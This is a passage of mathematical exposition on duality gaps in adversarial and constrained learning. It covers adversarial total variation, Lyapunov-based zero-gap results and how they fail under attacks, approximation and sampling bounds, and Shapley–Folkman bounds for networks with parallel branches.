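Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, start from a formula that splits the robust error into two parts. Let u(x), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the classifier predicts +1 at x, and let B(x) be the ball of radius ε around x. The adversarial total variation of u is

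$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big[\sup_{B(x)}u-u(x)\Big]dP_-(x)+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big[u(x)-\inf_{B(x)}u\Big]dP_+(x),$$

and the robust error is the clean error plus ε·TV. For a deterministic classifier, ε·TV is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. As ε shrinks, TV approaches a weighted length of the decision boundary, which explains the name.

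Their duality result rewrites TV as a maximum over random walks, which are rules that move each x to a random point at most ε away. The random walk is again the attacker's λ. Some random walk attains the maximum when u is continuous. For a general bounded u, the random walks have densities, and usually none attains the least upper bound, for the same reason as in the attacker's problem with fixed weights. The paper also describes the subgradients of TV, which replace the gradient where an example has several worst perturbations. On a compact space with continuous u, each subgradient shows where an optimal attack removes mass from the data and where it puts that mass. Bungert and Schmitt leave turning this into a training algorithm to later work.

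The equality holds for a fixed u, so by itself it does not justify swapping the order of minimizing over u and maximizing over random walks. When the data has a density, the swap follows from a standard minimax theorem. The theorem applies because the robust error is linear in u for a fixed random walk, and the functions with values between 0 and 1 form a convex set that is compact in a suitable weak topology. Thresholding then replaces u with a deterministic classifier.

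Even when the duality gap for a surrogate loss is zero, minimising that loss may not minimise the error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed adapt an example from earlier work in which both labels have the same distribution and the attacker can move any point to any other. For a convex loss φ, a function that outputs 0 everywhere is optimal, with robust loss φ(0) and an error rate of 1/2. A function that outputs 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else has a robust loss that tends to φ(0) as n grows, but its error rate is 1 for every n because the attacker can always move a point to where the output has the wrong sign.

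They prove that a continuous φ of the kind above avoids this failure for all data distributions exactly when C(1/2) < φ(0). Every convex loss violates this condition because it has C(1/2) = φ(0). The ramp loss satisfies it, with C(1/2) = 1/2 and φ(0) = 1.

### Lyapunov's theorem and average constraints

The clean-accuracy constraint can open a gap of its own, and the minimax theorem above has no such constraint. For finitely many constraints on average losses, a zero gap over a convex set of functions is a standard result if all the losses are convex in the output. Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is also zero for non-convex losses under four conditions:

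- The number of labels is finite.
- For each label, the distribution of inputs is non-atomic, which means that no single input has positive probability.
- The function space is decomposable: for any two functions f and g in it and any measurable set Z, it also contains the function that equals f on Z and g elsewhere.
- Slater's condition holds.

The second and third conditions let us apply Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Finitely many non-atomic finite measures on the same space give each set Z a list of values, one per measure. By the theorem, the lists for all possible sets Z form a convex set. In particular, for any fraction t, some single set contains exactly the fraction t of every measure. For example, a cake with several fillings can be cut so that one piece holds 30% of each filling.

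Let f and g be two functions, each with a list of average losses made up of the objective and the constrained quantities. For each average loss, define one measure that gives the contribution of any set of inputs to the loss of f, and another that does the same for g. These measures are non-atomic because the input distribution is. By Lyapunov's theorem, for any t between 0 and 1, there is a set Z whose value under every measure is t times that measure's total. If a function equals f on Z and g elsewhere, each of its average losses is t times that of f plus 1 − t times that of g. Decomposability ensures that this function is in the allowed class.

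The set of achievable lists of average losses is therefore convex, even though the loss is not. The supporting-hyperplane argument for convex programs then gives the multipliers, and strict feasibility ensures they are finite. The spliced function has the same average losses as a classifier that picks f with probability t and g otherwise, but it is deterministic because the input determines which of the two it uses. Earlier work on fairness constraints obtained a zero gap by optimising over distributions of models, which Chamon and colleagues point out is unnecessary.

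Regression, where the labels are continuous, also needs a uniform continuity assumption on the losses. The proof approximates the regression problem by classification problems with more and more classes. The theorem concerns the full data distribution rather than a finite training set, which does not meet the second condition because each of its N examples has probability 1/N.

### Why splicing fails against an attacker

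The argument assumes that the loss at x depends on the function only at x, but the robust loss depends on the function throughout a neighbourhood of x. Splicing f and g can therefore change the loss of any example whose neighbourhood crosses the boundary between them.

For example, suppose the inputs with each label are uniform on [0, 1], and the attacker can move each input by at most 0.1 without leaving the interval. The table gives the error rate for each label when the classifier predicts +1 on a set Z and −1 elsewhere. By symmetry, the two rates are equal in the last three rows.

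| Set Z | Errors without attack (label +1, label −1) | Errors under attack (label +1, label −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| [0.25, 0.75] | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Every other strip of width 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Without an attacker, all three splices achieve the average of the first two rows. Under attack, each seam adds 0.1 to both error rates, and the attacker can flip every example when the strips are narrow.

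These extra errors create a duality gap. Suppose the defender minimises the attacked error on label +1 while keeping the attacked error on label −1 at or below 0.5. An example with label +1 is safe only if the classifier predicts +1 everywhere within 0.1 of it. Every example with label −1 within 0.2 of that safe example is then vulnerable. If the safe inputs with label +1 cover a total length s, the vulnerable inputs with label −1 cover at least s + 0.2. The constraint therefore requires s ≤ 0.3, so the lowest attacked error on label +1 is 0.7, which Z = [0, 0.4] achieves.

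The dual attaches a multiplier μ to the constraint. Always predicting −1 gives a Lagrangian of 1 − μ/2, and always predicting +1 gives μ/2, so the dual value is at most 0.5 for every μ. At μ = 1 it is exactly 0.5, because the two error rates of any classifier add up to at least 1. The gap is 0.2. If the constraint instead counts errors on unattacked negative inputs, the optimum is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1.

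The example meets all four conditions of Chamon and colleagues, since always predicting −1 satisfies the constraint strictly. It falls outside their theorem only because it uses robust losses. Their theorem takes the data distributions as fixed, so it covers a constraint on the loss under a fixed distribution of perturbations, such as random noise. They state that a worst-case distribution that depends on the model is beyond their paper's scope.

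The minimax theorem for the error count still holds here. It allows any finite measures, and the multiplier μ only changes the weight of label −1, so the theorem applies to the Lagrangian at every μ. Making the attacker commit first therefore does not lower the dual value, and the whole gap of 0.2 comes from moving the constraint into the Lagrangian.

Lyapunov's theorem also cannot handle the epigraph form directly, because that form has infinitely many constraints. For example, a measurable set Z can contain exactly half of [0, s] for finitely many values of s between 0 and 1, but not for all of them at once, because around almost every point a measurable set fills either nearly all or nearly none of a small enough interval. A set of alternating narrow strips can come as close as we like. Similarly, J. J. Uhl's extension of the theorem to infinite dimensions shows that, under suitable conditions,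 the set of achievable lists becomes convex once we add its limit points.

In 2022, Dionysis Kalogerias and Spyridon Pougkakiotis used Uhl's theorem to prove that the duality gap is zero for constraints on risk measures such as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a given worst fraction of cases. In 2023, Kalogerias proved a version for constrained learning that treats classification and regression together. In these problems, the worst cases are examples from the data distribution, and the loss on each example still depends on the function's value at one input. Approximation by narrow strips does not carry over to adversarial training, because the attacker does best on narrow strips.

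With a convex loss, classifiers can be averaged instead of spliced. Robey and colleagues assume such a loss for their bound on the gap from the clean-accuracy constraint. If the example uses the hinge loss instead of the error count, an output of 1 everywhere has a loss of 0 on label +1 and 2 on label −1, and an output of −1 everywhere has the reverse. Averaging the two outputs gives 0 everywhere, with a loss of 1 on each label. Because this output is constant, an attacker can't change it by perturbing the input.

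## Bounding the gap by the richness of the network class and the size of the sample

Averaging the outputs of the two predictors in the earlier example closed the gap, but the averaged predictor was not in the class. If the class contained a network close to every such average, the gap would be small. The approximation error ν measures how closely networks in the class can match these averages, and for a convex loss it bounds the gap for any architecture.

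### A gap of at most Mν

The convex hull of H contains all weighted averages of networks in H and the limits of those averages. Suppose that for every function φ in the hull, some network f in H has outputs within ν of φ's at every input the attacker can reach. Suppose also that the loss is convex in the output and has Lipschitz constant M, so a change of ν in the output changes the loss by at most Mν.

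The proof starts from a randomised classifier and turns it into a single network. By the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, some mixture of networks has a worst-case expected loss of D*, or as close to D* as we like. Let φ be the average of the outputs of the networks in that mixture. Because the loss is convex, averaging does no worse than randomising, so the robust loss of φ is at most D*. Now replace φ with a network f within ν of it. The loss rises by at most Mν under each perturbation, so its maximum over Δ also rises by at most Mν. The robust loss of f is at least P*, because f belongs to the class. Therefore

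$$P^\star-D^\star\ \le\ M\nu .$$

In the two-predictor example, the loss is one minus the probability of the true label, so M = 1. Each predictor differs from the average of the two by 1/2, so ν = 1/2, and the bound equals the gap.

The bound can fail if the loss is not convex. With the concave loss 1 − (θ − δ)² and θ as the output, the possible outputs fill the interval [−1, 1], which is convex, so ν = 0, but the gap is 1.

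### Why the largest error matters

The bound measures ν by the largest error over all perturbed inputs. The earlier example, in which each of k predictors fails under a different perturbation, shows that an average error would not be enough.

| Predictors k | Duality gap | Largest error ν | Average error over the k perturbations | Largest error for averages of two predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
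| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

With 100 predictors, every function in the hull is within 0.02 of some predictor on average, but the gap is almost 1. Each predictor is far from the mean of all 100 under only one perturbation, and the attacker chooses that perturbation.

Chamon and colleagues define ν as an average error, but the robust loss requires the stricter definition. An average error is enough for their theory because they take the data distributions as fixed. If f differs from φ by ν on average over a fixed distribution, the average losses of f and φ differ by at most Mν.

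The last column of the table is relevant to Robey and colleagues, who assume only that each weighted average of two networks has some network within α of it. This is weaker than assuming that networks can approximate the whole hull. In the table, α stays at 1/2 while the gap approaches 1, so a bound of Mα does not hold for the swap between attacker and defender. We can approximate an average of more networks by merging them in pairs, but each round of merging may add another α to the error. An average of eight networks with equal weights takes three rounds, so the error is at most 3α.

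The bound is tight in the table but can be far too large elsewhere. If we add a third predictor that always gives the true label probability 1/2 to the two-predictor example, the gap falls to zero. But ν is still 1/4, because the point halfway between the new predictor and an old one is at least 1/4 away from every predictor. The proof uses only the distance from H to the average of an optimal mixture, whereas ν covers every function in the hull.

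The bound also depends on what counts as the output. In the earlier variant with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and a logarithmic loss, the gap is 1.10. If the output is the probability p, M is 10 and ν is 0.4, which gives a bound of 4. If the output is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the loss is still convex. M is then 1 and ν is 2.20, which gives a bound of 2.20.

### The price of the clean-accuracy constraint

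A limit ρ on the average clean loss makes it harder to replace a function φ in the hull with a real network. If φ meets the limit exactly, a network within ν of φ may exceed it by up to Mν. Requiring φ to meet the tighter limit ρ − Mν ensures that the nearby network meets the original one.

Write R for the average robust loss and C for the average clean loss. The original and the tightened problem have almost the same Lagrangian:

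| Part of the Lagrangian | Limit ρ | Limit ρ − Mν | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | R(φ) | R(φ) | 0 |
| Priced constraint | μ(C(φ) − ρ) | μ(C(φ) − ρ + Mν) | μMν |

Let P_t be the optimal value of the tightened problem over the hull, and let μ_t be its optimal multiplier. With L for the Lagrangian of the original problem,

$$D_c^\star\ \ge\ \min_{f\in H}L(f,\mu_t)\ \ge\ \min_{\phi\in\mathrm{hull}}L(\phi,\mu_t)\ =\ P_t-\mu_tM\nu\ \ge\ P_c^\star-M\nu-\mu_tM\nu .$$

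The dual value is at least what any single price achieves, which gives the first inequality, and the hull contains H, which gives the second. The equality uses the difference in the table and the fact that a convex problem over the hull has no gap, provided that Slater's condition holds. For the final step, take the optimal φ of the tightened problem and a network within ν of it. The network meets the limit ρ, and its robust loss is at most P_t + Mν. The result is

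$$P_c^\star-D_c^\star\ \le\ (1+\mu_t)\,M\nu .$$

Chamon and colleagues prove this bound for any finite number of constraints on average losses, with the sum of the multipliers in place of μ_t. The 1 in the bound accounts for the increase in the objective from replacing φ with a network, and μ_t accounts for the increase from tightening the limit so that the network still meets the original one.

Robey and colleagues state a bound for the adversarial problem in which the approximation term is Mα, without the multiplier. A class of four networks shows that this term is too small. In this example, the loss is again one minus the probability of the true label, and the limit is ρ = 0.19.

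| Network | Clean loss | Robust loss | Dual objective at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

Only networks 1 and 2 meet the limit, so the primal value is 0.7. The dual value is 0.52, so the gap is 0.18. The average of two neighbouring networks differs from each of them by 0.05 on the clean input and by 0.1 on the worst perturbed input, so α and ν are both 0.1. The gap is larger than Mα = 0.1 but smaller than (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. The example also has the margin that Robey and colleagues require, because the clean loss of network 1 is below ρ − Mα = 0.09.

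However, averages of two networks are enough here if the multiplier is included. With a single constraint, a mixture of at most two networks attains the dual value, one on each side of the limit, like A and B in the first section's table. Each further constraint can add another network to the mixture. Moving the attacker's maximum outside the minimum over weights is equivalent to assigning a multiplier to a constraint for every perturbation, so that step needs the whole hull. If ν covers the whole hull, the bound (1 + μ_t)Mν also holds for the lower dual value that results when the attacker commits to λ before the weights are chosen.

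A large multiplier weakens the bound, so it helps to know how large μ_t can be. If the loss lies between 0 and B, and some network's clean loss is ξ below ρ − Mν, then μ_t is at most B/ξ. In the four-network example this gives 1/0.09, or about 11, while the true multiplier is 2. Robey and colleagues have a simpler estimate for the multiplier of the untightened problem over the hull. If a network has zero clean loss and a robust loss of r, that multiplier is at most r/ρ, which is about 4.7 in the example.

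### Limits that apply to every data point

A limit on the average loss still allows a very high loss on some examples. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that minimise one average loss subject to a limit on another loss at almost every point z of a distribution. If z is an example with a random perturbation from Δ added, this constraint bounds the robust loss of almost every example.

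For convex losses, they prove that

$$P^\star-D^\star\ \le\ M\nu\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_t(z)\big]+M\nu_0 .$$

Here ν₀ is the average error of the nearest network on the data in the objective, and ν is its largest error on the data in the constraints. The function λ_t gives the optimal Lagrange multiplier at each point when all the limits are tightened by Mν. Its average is roughly the rate at which the optimal value rises as all the limits tighten together. The proof follows the same chain of inequalities as above.

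The formula also reduces to the simpler bound for plain adversarial training, Mν. In the epigraph form, the multipliers for each example sum to 1, so the total multiplier in the formula is 1. The objective contains only the ceilings t and no network output, so there is no ν₀ term. The theorem requires a strongly convex objective, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so it does not cover the epigraph form. The proof through randomised classifiers does not need this condition.

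### What a finite sample adds

In practice, we compute the dual value from N training examples. Call the resulting primal and dual values P̂* and D̂*. The standard assumption is uniform convergence: with high probability, the average robust loss on the training set is within ζ of the true average for every network in the class at once. Then P̂* is within ζ of P*. For the training set itself, the gap P̂* − D̂* lies between 0 and Mν. Combining the two gives

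$$-\zeta\ \le\ P^\star-\hat D^\star\ \le\ M\nu+\zeta .$$

The left-hand side shows that D̂* can exceed P* by as much as ζ, so the empirical dual value, unlike D*, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on P*.

With constraints on average losses, Chamon and colleagues prove that

$$|P_c^\star-\hat D_c^\star|\ \le\ (1+\mu_{\max})(M\nu+\zeta),$$

where μ_max is the largest total price among the optimal multipliers of the problems in the proof. The counterpart in Robey and colleagues is Mα + (1 + μ_max)ζ, in which the multiplier affects the sampling error but not the approximation error. The four-network example rules this out even when ζ = 0.

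Suppose M = 1, ν = 0.05, ζ = 0.02 and the multiplier is 2. The table shows how the two bounds change as these numbers change.

| Change | Plain adversarial training | With the clean-accuracy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Four times the data, so ζ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| A richer class, with ν = 0.025 and ζ unchanged | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| A looser limit, so the multiplier is 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.105 |

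More data lowers only ζ, typically at a rate of 1/√N, so the term with ν remains however large the dataset is. A richer class usually lowers ν but raises ζ, because a class that can fit more functions can also fit more noise. Chamon and colleagues point out that this trade-off also depends on the difficulty of the constraints. When data is scarce, loosening a constraint can bring the dual value closer to the optimum.

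The order of the steps in the proofs also matters, because uniform convergence is required only for the networks. Their convex hull is a much larger class and may not satisfy it. The proofs therefore use the hull only with the true distribution or with a fixed training set, and never to compare the two.

Sampling can also change which models satisfy a constraint. In an example by Chamon and colleagues, the better of two linear models meets its constraints with no margin. For almost every training set, however large, sampling error makes that model violate one of them. Solving the constrained problem on the sample then returns the other model, whose loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16. Their theorem excludes such cases by requiring that some model satisfy the constraints with a margin.

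### Uniform convergence for the robust loss

Classical results establish uniform convergence for the ordinary loss of many network classes. Robey and colleagues note that these results do not imply uniform convergence for the robust loss. They therefore assume it, citing growing evidence that it holds for deep networks.

For a fixed architecture with bounded weights, a covering argument proves it. Choose K networks such that every network in the class is within ε of one of them at all perturbed inputs. Moving to the nearest of the K networks changes the robust loss by at most Mε, both on the training set and on average over the true distribution. A standard bound for K networks then gives, with probability at least 1 − q,

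$$\zeta\ \le\ 2M\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/q)}{2N}} .$$

So ζ shrinks to zero as N grows, but ln K grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even if each weight added only 1 to ln K, the square root would be about 10, ten times what a trivial bound gives for a loss between 0 and B.

Another standard bound uses the VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of high and low loss a class can produce. In the version Chamon and colleagues use, 50,000 examples guarantee ζ ≤ 0.1 with 99% confidence only if the VC dimension is at most 42, which is tiny for a deep network. The actual ζ may be far smaller than these bounds, but the theory does not prove it.

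### Rare examples and clipped multipliers

Limits at every data point are harder to learn from a sample than limits on averages. Boero and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable:

$$\min_\theta\ (\theta-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\le x\ \text{ for almost every }x,$$

where x lies between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The constraint forces θ ≤ 0, so the optimum is θ = 0 and P* = 1. The problem is convex and has no duality gap. The optimal multiplier puts a mass of 2 on the single point x = 0.

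A sample enforces the constraint only at the points it contains. If the smallest point is x₁, the empirical optimum is θ = x₁, and both empirical values are (1 − x₁)². The error is 2x₁ − x₁², which depends only on how close the sample comes to zero. The table compares a uniform distribution with one where the probability of a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x), which makes small values extremely rare. For each distribution, x₁ is set to the point below which a fraction 1/N of the distribution lies.

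| Sample size N | Error, uniform x | Error, small x very rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |

In the right-hand column the error falls only as 1/log N, and it can fall even more slowly for other distributions. Uniform convergence holds in every case, since the objective does not depend on x and the sample average of θ − x converges at the usual rate of 1/√N, but this does not control the smallest x.

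In the theory, the measure of this difficulty is the ratio of the dual multiplier at each point to the probability of sampling that point. If this ratio never exceeds γ, the empirical dual value is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors of the objective and the constraint. In the example, the ratio is infinite because the multiplier is concentrated on a point with probability zero.

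To fix this, Boero and colleagues clip the multipliers at γ. They prove that this gives the dual of a relaxed problem, in which any point may violate its limit with a penalty of γ per unit of violation. The bound 2ζ₀ + γζ then always holds, but it applies to the relaxed problem. For uniform x, the clipped dual value is γ/(γ + 2) and the solution is θ = 2/(γ + 2). With γ = 18, the value is 0.9 instead of 1, and θ = 0.1 violates the constraint for a tenth of the data. A larger γ brings the solution closer to that of the original problem but requires more data.

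The same paper tests clipping on a classifier that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will solve a coding task. Most of the training data comes from the MBPP benchmark, and much less comes from the HumanEval benchmark. Compared with ordinary training, clipped training raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%.

The earlier *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) also covers constraints at every point, but it only guarantees that the learned model's loss won't be much higher than P*. A sample imposes fewer constraints than the full distribution, so the empirical optimum can fall below P*, as in the example. Boero and colleagues therefore require both an upper and a lower bound.

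Plain adversarial training avoids the problem of rare examples. The multipliers for each example add up to one, so no example has more influence than its share of the data. The attacker may concentrate its distribution on a few perturbations, but it searches for them instead of relying on a sample to contain them. A method that draws perturbations at random loses this advantage, because the worst δ may be as rare as the values of x near zero.

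### How large is ν for a real network?

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that ν can be as small as we like if the network is large enough, but they do not give ν for a particular network. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro write in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) that determining ν exactly is generally not straightforward, and Chamon and colleagues list it among the constants that are often hard to estimate. The bounds in this section take ν as given.

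Computing ν requires finding the function in the hull that is hardest to approximate, then the network closest to that function, and then the perturbed input where the two differ most. This is difficult for a deep network because each search is non-convex. One could average the outputs of two trained networks, fit a third network of the same architecture to the average, and use an adversarial attack to look for the input where the third network and the average differ most. The resulting difference would be neither an upper nor a lower bound on ν. It could be too high because the fitting missed a closer network, or too low because the attack missed the largest difference or because some other average is harder to approximate.

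An experiment by Elenter and colleagues provides indirect evidence that richer classes behave as the theory predicts. They trained two-layer networks to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with limits on how much the prediction may change when the defendant's recorded race or gender changes. They varied the richness of the class by first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. As the class became richer, the largest constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten. The evidence is indirect because the experiment does not measure ν, and its constraints concern averages over a few fixed changes rather than worst-case attacks.

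### From a small gap to a good network

A bound on the gap limits the difference between two optimal values, but it does not guarantee that a dual method returns a good network. This is known as the primal recovery problem. In the first section's table of three networks, the gap was small, but the dual method returned A or B instead of the optimal network C.

The theorems of Chamon et al. and Robey et al. guarantee that at least one network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier satisfies the constraints, up to sampling error. B is such a network, but A, which violates the limit on clean loss, minimises the Lagrangian equally well, and the procedure does not favour B over A. The guarantee also does not mean that B's robust loss is close to the optimum.

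We can check this after training. If f minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal price μ, then the Lagrangian equals the dual value, and rearranging it gives

$$R(f)=D_c^\star+\mu\,\big(\rho-C(f)\big)\ \le\ P_c^\star+\mu\,\big(\rho-C(f)\big).$$

The last term is the complementary-slackness error, which is the multiplier ν times the unused part of the limit. For B it is 2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.20, so B's robust loss could be up to 0.20 above the optimum. If the error is near zero and the network stays within the limit, the network is nearly optimal for any value of ν.

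Boero and colleagues use the same quantity, averaged over the training points, for constraints imposed at every point. They prove that some minimiser of the empirical Lagrangian satisfies the constraint on nearly all of the data. This minimiser's objective value differs from P* by at most the larger of the gap bound and the complementary-slackness error, plus sampling errors. They do not bound the complementary-slackness error in advance, but one can compute it after solving the empirical dual problem.

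For plain adversarial training, the corresponding quantity is the robust loss of the trained network minus its average loss under the committed attack λ. In the earlier example with linear classifiers, w = (1, 1) was a best reply to the optimal attack, with a loss of 0.3, but its robust loss was 0.5. The difference of 0.2 reveals the problem even though the duality gap is zero. Computing this difference requires the true robust loss, and estimating that loss with a weak attack would make the difference look too small.

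Elenter and colleagues prove the stronger result that every network minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier has constraint values close to those of the best feasible function in the hull. Besides convex Lipschitz losses and a class that comes within ν of the hull, the theorem requires an objective that is strongly convex in the network's outputs, smooth losses, a strengthened Slater's condition, and constraints whose gradients at the optimum are linearly independent.

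The distance between the constraint values is proportional to √ν, while the gap bound is proportional to ν. To see why, fix the price at μ, and let φ minimise the Lagrangian over the hull and f minimise it over the networks. Some network is within ν of φ, so the Lagrangian at f is at most (1 + μ)Mν above its minimum. A function with strong convexity constant c rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. The distance between f and φ is therefore at most

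$$\sqrt{2(1+\mu)M\nu/c}\,,$$

and the constraint values differ by at most M times this distance. The full theorem has a further term of the same order, because the optimal price for the networks may differ from the optimal price for the hull.

The square root makes a large difference. Suppose there is one constraint and all the constants, including the multipliers, equal 1. With ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.02, but the theorem guarantees only that the constraint value is within 0.6 of the target. Reducing that margin to 0.06 would require ν = 0.0001.

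The recidivism experiment shows why such a guarantee is useful. Once accuracy had settled during training, each constraint but one failed in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one constraint failed in 85% of them. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually produce a network that violates a constraint. But the violations were small, and the final network had about the same accuracy and constraint values as a classifier that picks one of the networks from the run at random for each prediction. Theorems for non-convex problems usually rely on this kind of randomisation.

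The theorem does not apply directly to an objective or constraint based on the robust loss. It uses the average squared difference as the distance between functions, and a narrow spike near one perturbed input can raise the robust loss sharply while barely changing that average. The robust loss is also not strongly convex in the outputs. Changing the output at a perturbation that is not the worst one may leave the robust loss unchanged, so functions that are far apart can have the same robust loss.

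## Network width and architectures with a small or zero gap

The bound Mν is hard to apply to a deep network because ν is hard to compute. It is easier to apply when the network's output is the average of many similar parts, called branches. Averaging two such networks gives a network of the same kind with twice as many branches. A network with enough branches can therefore approximate any function in the convex hull of its class.

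For example, suppose the classifier averages the outputs of I branches, and each branch is one of the k predictors from the earlier example. Each predictor fails under a different perturbation, so the classifier's loss under a perturbation is the share of branches that fail under it. The dual value is 1/k for every I, because adding branches does not change the convex hull. The defender does best by spreading the branches as evenly as possible over the k predictors.

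| Branches I | Gap for k = 2 | Gap for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.323 |
| 11 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 101 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

### The Shapley–Folkman lemma

*Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex* (Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov, 2018) illustrates the general principle with a four-pointed star whose sides curve inwards. The star's convex hull is a diamond. The set of all midpoints between a point in one copy of the star and a point in a second copy fills more of the diamond than the star does. With ten copies, the averages nearly fill it.

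By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, any point in the convex hull of a sum of I sets in m-dimensional space can be written as a sum of I points, one for each set, where at most m come from the convex hull of their set and the rest come from the set itself. Since m does not grow with I, nearly all the points come from the original sets when I is large. According to *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (2016), economists first used the lemma to prove that markets with non-convex preferences have approximate equilibria.

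The proof is a counting argument like the earlier one about atoms. Each point gets I extra coordinates that record which set it belongs to. The vectors then have m + I coordinates, so by Carathéodory's theorem at most m + I points are needed. Each set needs at least one of them, which leaves at most m further points, so at most m sets use more than one.

The lemma bounds the duality gap of a separable problem, in which both the objective and the constraints are sums over separate variables:

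$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_I}\ \sum_{i=1}^I f_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^I A_ix_i\le b .$$

With m constraints, each choice of $x_i$ gives a point $(f_i(x_i),A_ix_i)$ in m + 1 dimensions. The primal problem looks for the lowest cost in the sum of these sets, and the dual looks for the lowest cost in the sum's convex hull. By the lemma, the dual solution differs from a real one in at most m + 1 terms. Let ρ be the greatest height of any $f_i$ above its convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies below it. If each $x_i$ ranges over a convex set, then

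$$P-D\ \le\ (m+1)\,\rho .$$

*Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) points out that the bound depends on the number of constraints but not on the number of summands, so the gap is at most (m + 1)ρ/I if the objective is an average instead of a sum. For smooth problems, *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) shows that the non-convexity of the sum can vanish as the number of summands grows, even when the sum is not divided by I.

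### Networks with parallel branches

Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to networks of the form

$$f(w;x)=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^I f_i(w_i;x).$$

Each branch may have any depth and any continuous activation function. A network with one hidden layer is the special case in which every branch is a single neuron. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·f/τ), a hinge loss with an adjustable margin τ. The only constraint is a limit on the weights, (1/I) Σ hᵢ(wᵢ) ≤ K, where each hᵢ is a convex penalty such as the squared length of wᵢ.

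Their main assumption is that τ exceeds y·f for all allowed weights and almost every example. The hinge then never reaches its flat part, so the loss is linear in the output and splits into a sum over branches. Suppose also that each branch's weights range over a compact convex set, that $f_i$ and $h_i$ are continuous in the weights, and that some choice of weights meets the budget. The theorem states that

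$$0\ \le\ \frac{P-D}{\Delta_{\text{worst}}}\ \le\ \frac2I .$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ measures the non-convexity of a single branch. At given weights w, this non-convexity is the lowest average loss the branch can reach with a penalty no larger than at w, minus the convex envelope of the branch's loss at w. $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ is the largest such difference over all weights and branches.

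The proof represents each branch by its possible pairs of penalty and loss, a set of points in the plane. By the lemma, some optimal point of the hull has at most two branches that average several weight vectors. The proof replaces each of these averages with a single weight vector. Because the penalty is convex, averaging the weights does not increase it, and by the definition of $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ some weight vector with no larger penalty has a loss at most $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ higher than before. Each of the at most two replacements therefore adds at most $\Delta_{\text{worst}}/I$ to the network's loss.

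The assumption on τ is restrictive because branches gain nothing by complementing each other when the loss is linear. If all branches have the same architecture, the minimisation problem is the same for each of them at any given value of the multiplier on the budget constraint. The dual value then does not depend on the number of branches, so adding branches can lower the optimal loss by at most the duality gap of a single branch. In ordinary networks, branches can complement each other, which this model does not capture. Zhang and colleagues leave more general losses as an open question.

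In one of their experiments, a ReLU network with 11 hidden neurons labels 1,000 synthetic examples, and stochastic gradient descent then trains networks of various widths on them, 100 times per width. Training came within 10⁻⁵ of the global minimum in 2 runs with 10 neurons, 29 with 15 and 75 with 21. The plotted loss surfaces on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also look smoother and more bowl-shaped as the number of branches grows. These results show that wide networks are easier to train, which is consistent with a small gap but does not establish one, since the experiments do not measure the gap. The synthetic experiments also use τ = 1, for which the theorem's assumption need not hold.

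The theorem concerns ordinary training. The paper says its results hold for "adversarial data", meaning an arbitrary data distribution, not perturbed inputs.

### What happens with infinitely many constraints

An attacker applies the same perturbation to every branch, so the robust loss is not a sum of separate branch losses. The epigraph form restores the sum, but it has a constraint for every perturbation of every example. Suppose there are T such constraints, the network averages I branches, the loss is linear in the output, and the loss of one branch varies by at most B. The loss profiles then lie in T dimensions, so the Shapley–Folkman lemma implies that at most T branches need to be replaced. Each replacement changes every entry of the average profile by at most B/I, so the gap is at most TB/I. This bound is only useful if there are more branches than constraints, and it is infinite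 if there are infinitely many perturbations.

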